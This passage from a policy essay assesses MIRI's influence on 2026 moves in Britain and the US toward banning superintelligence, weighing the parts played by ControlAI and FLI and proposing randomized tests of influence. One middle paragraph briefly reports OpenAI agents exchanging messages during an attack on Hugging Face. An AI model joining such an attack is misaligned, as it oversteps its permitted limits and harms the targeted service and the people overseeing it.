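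Companies continued to develop AI. The day before Sanders's speech in December, Jeff Bezos presented Ergo, a new Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone may download and modify. MIRI's draft agreement limits post-training because of models like this one.

### How much MIRI contributed

MIRI asked for a halt in 2023, and politicians were asking for one in 2026. Its role in that change is unclear, because several other groups and events pushed the same way and their contributions are easier to trace than MIRI's.

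In Britain, ControlAI has the best claim to credit. It wrote Sobel's bill and published the letter supporting it. Between December 2024 and the spring of 2026, its team of about three policy advisers persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign a statement recognising the risk of extinction from AI. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Hunt began by thanking ControlAI for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026. A legislator's thanks are much stronger evidence of a group's influence than the group's own account of its success.

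In the United States, ControlAI played a smaller part than some of its opponents believe. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative website, repeats a journalist's claim that the group drafted Sanders's bill in London. The journalist cites a line from *TIME*, which states only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on the U.S. one". Miotti separately says he shared his own draft with congressional offices in both parties.

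FLI organised the October 2025 statement, and Sanders had already used FLI's work. In March 2026 he proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would have stopped the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety. The bill's opening findings cite Hinton, Bengio, the 2025 statement and an earlier FLI letter calling for a six-month pause.

The summer's incidents and a resignation added urgency to the call for a halt. Sanders's announcement quotes messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the attack on Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Miotti emphasises that the 70 British parliamentarians published their letter only three days later.

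However, these events cannot have started the movement for a ban. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel asked the government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. In early January 2026, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international prohibition (Hansard, 2026). The incidents probably brought in supporters and made the subject harder to avoid, but the proposals in the bills predated them.

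#### A possible indirect influence

MIRI may have influenced the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban in March 2023, when FLI was asking for a six-month pause. By 2025 FLI was also asking for a prohibition. It could have changed its position because of MIRI, because AI had progressed, or because the six-month pause had not happened.

In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel wrote that nobody will control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". Yudkowsky and Soares limit the thesis of their book in almost the same way. Sobel or ControlAI may have taken the wording from them, but people who share a concern often share its vocabulary, and Sobel predicted loss of control, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die.

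This kind of influence would fit MIRI's strategy of making an extreme argument in public while other groups built coalitions. If the strategy worked, other groups' names would appear on the bills. But MIRI could use the same reasoning to claim credit for nearly any success in the field, so it isn't evidence by itself. MIRI's reports of what members of Congress have told it are also weak evidence, because MIRI raises money by pointing to its influence and officials are often polite to visitors.

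#### What a fair test would need

The simplest way to test MIRI's influence would be for an outside researcher to ask Sanders, Casar, Sobel and their staff which books, meetings and events changed their minds, without mentioning MIRI first. The researcher could then compare their answers with the dates of MIRI's meetings and with earlier drafts of the bills. If an office began work on a ban before it had any contact with MIRI, that would be evidence against direct influence, though an article its staff had read years before could still have affected them.

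MIRI could get more convincing evidence from an experiment in which it chose 200 legislative offices that have taken no position, offered briefings to a random half, and recorded six months later how many publicly supported a halt. If 20 of the 100 offices offered briefings did so and only 10 of the others, the margin of error would be almost as large as the difference of 10 percentage points, so even a doubling of support would be barely distinguishable from chance. Staff in different offices also talk to one another, which would make a real effect look smaller. The test would still be worth running, because MIRI would learn at least whether its briefings greatly increased support or reduced it.

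To measure the effect on the public, researchers could randomly assign people to read a chapter of MIRI's book, a more moderate argument or something unrelated, then ask them all the same question about a ban on superintelligence several weeks later. This would test MIRI's belief that its blunt message persuades better than a softer one. The comparison with the moderate argument matters more than whether the book persuades anyone, because MIRI's alternative was to make a milder case to the same audience.

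Any such test should count the people MIRI puts off. RedState presented the ban to its readers as a plan for government control of AI, and Axios notes that some critics consider talk of doom another form of advertising for the industry. MIRI is not solely responsible for either reaction. But if an uncompromising campaign wins over some officials and makes others dismiss the whole subject, counting only the first group would exaggerate the campaign's success.
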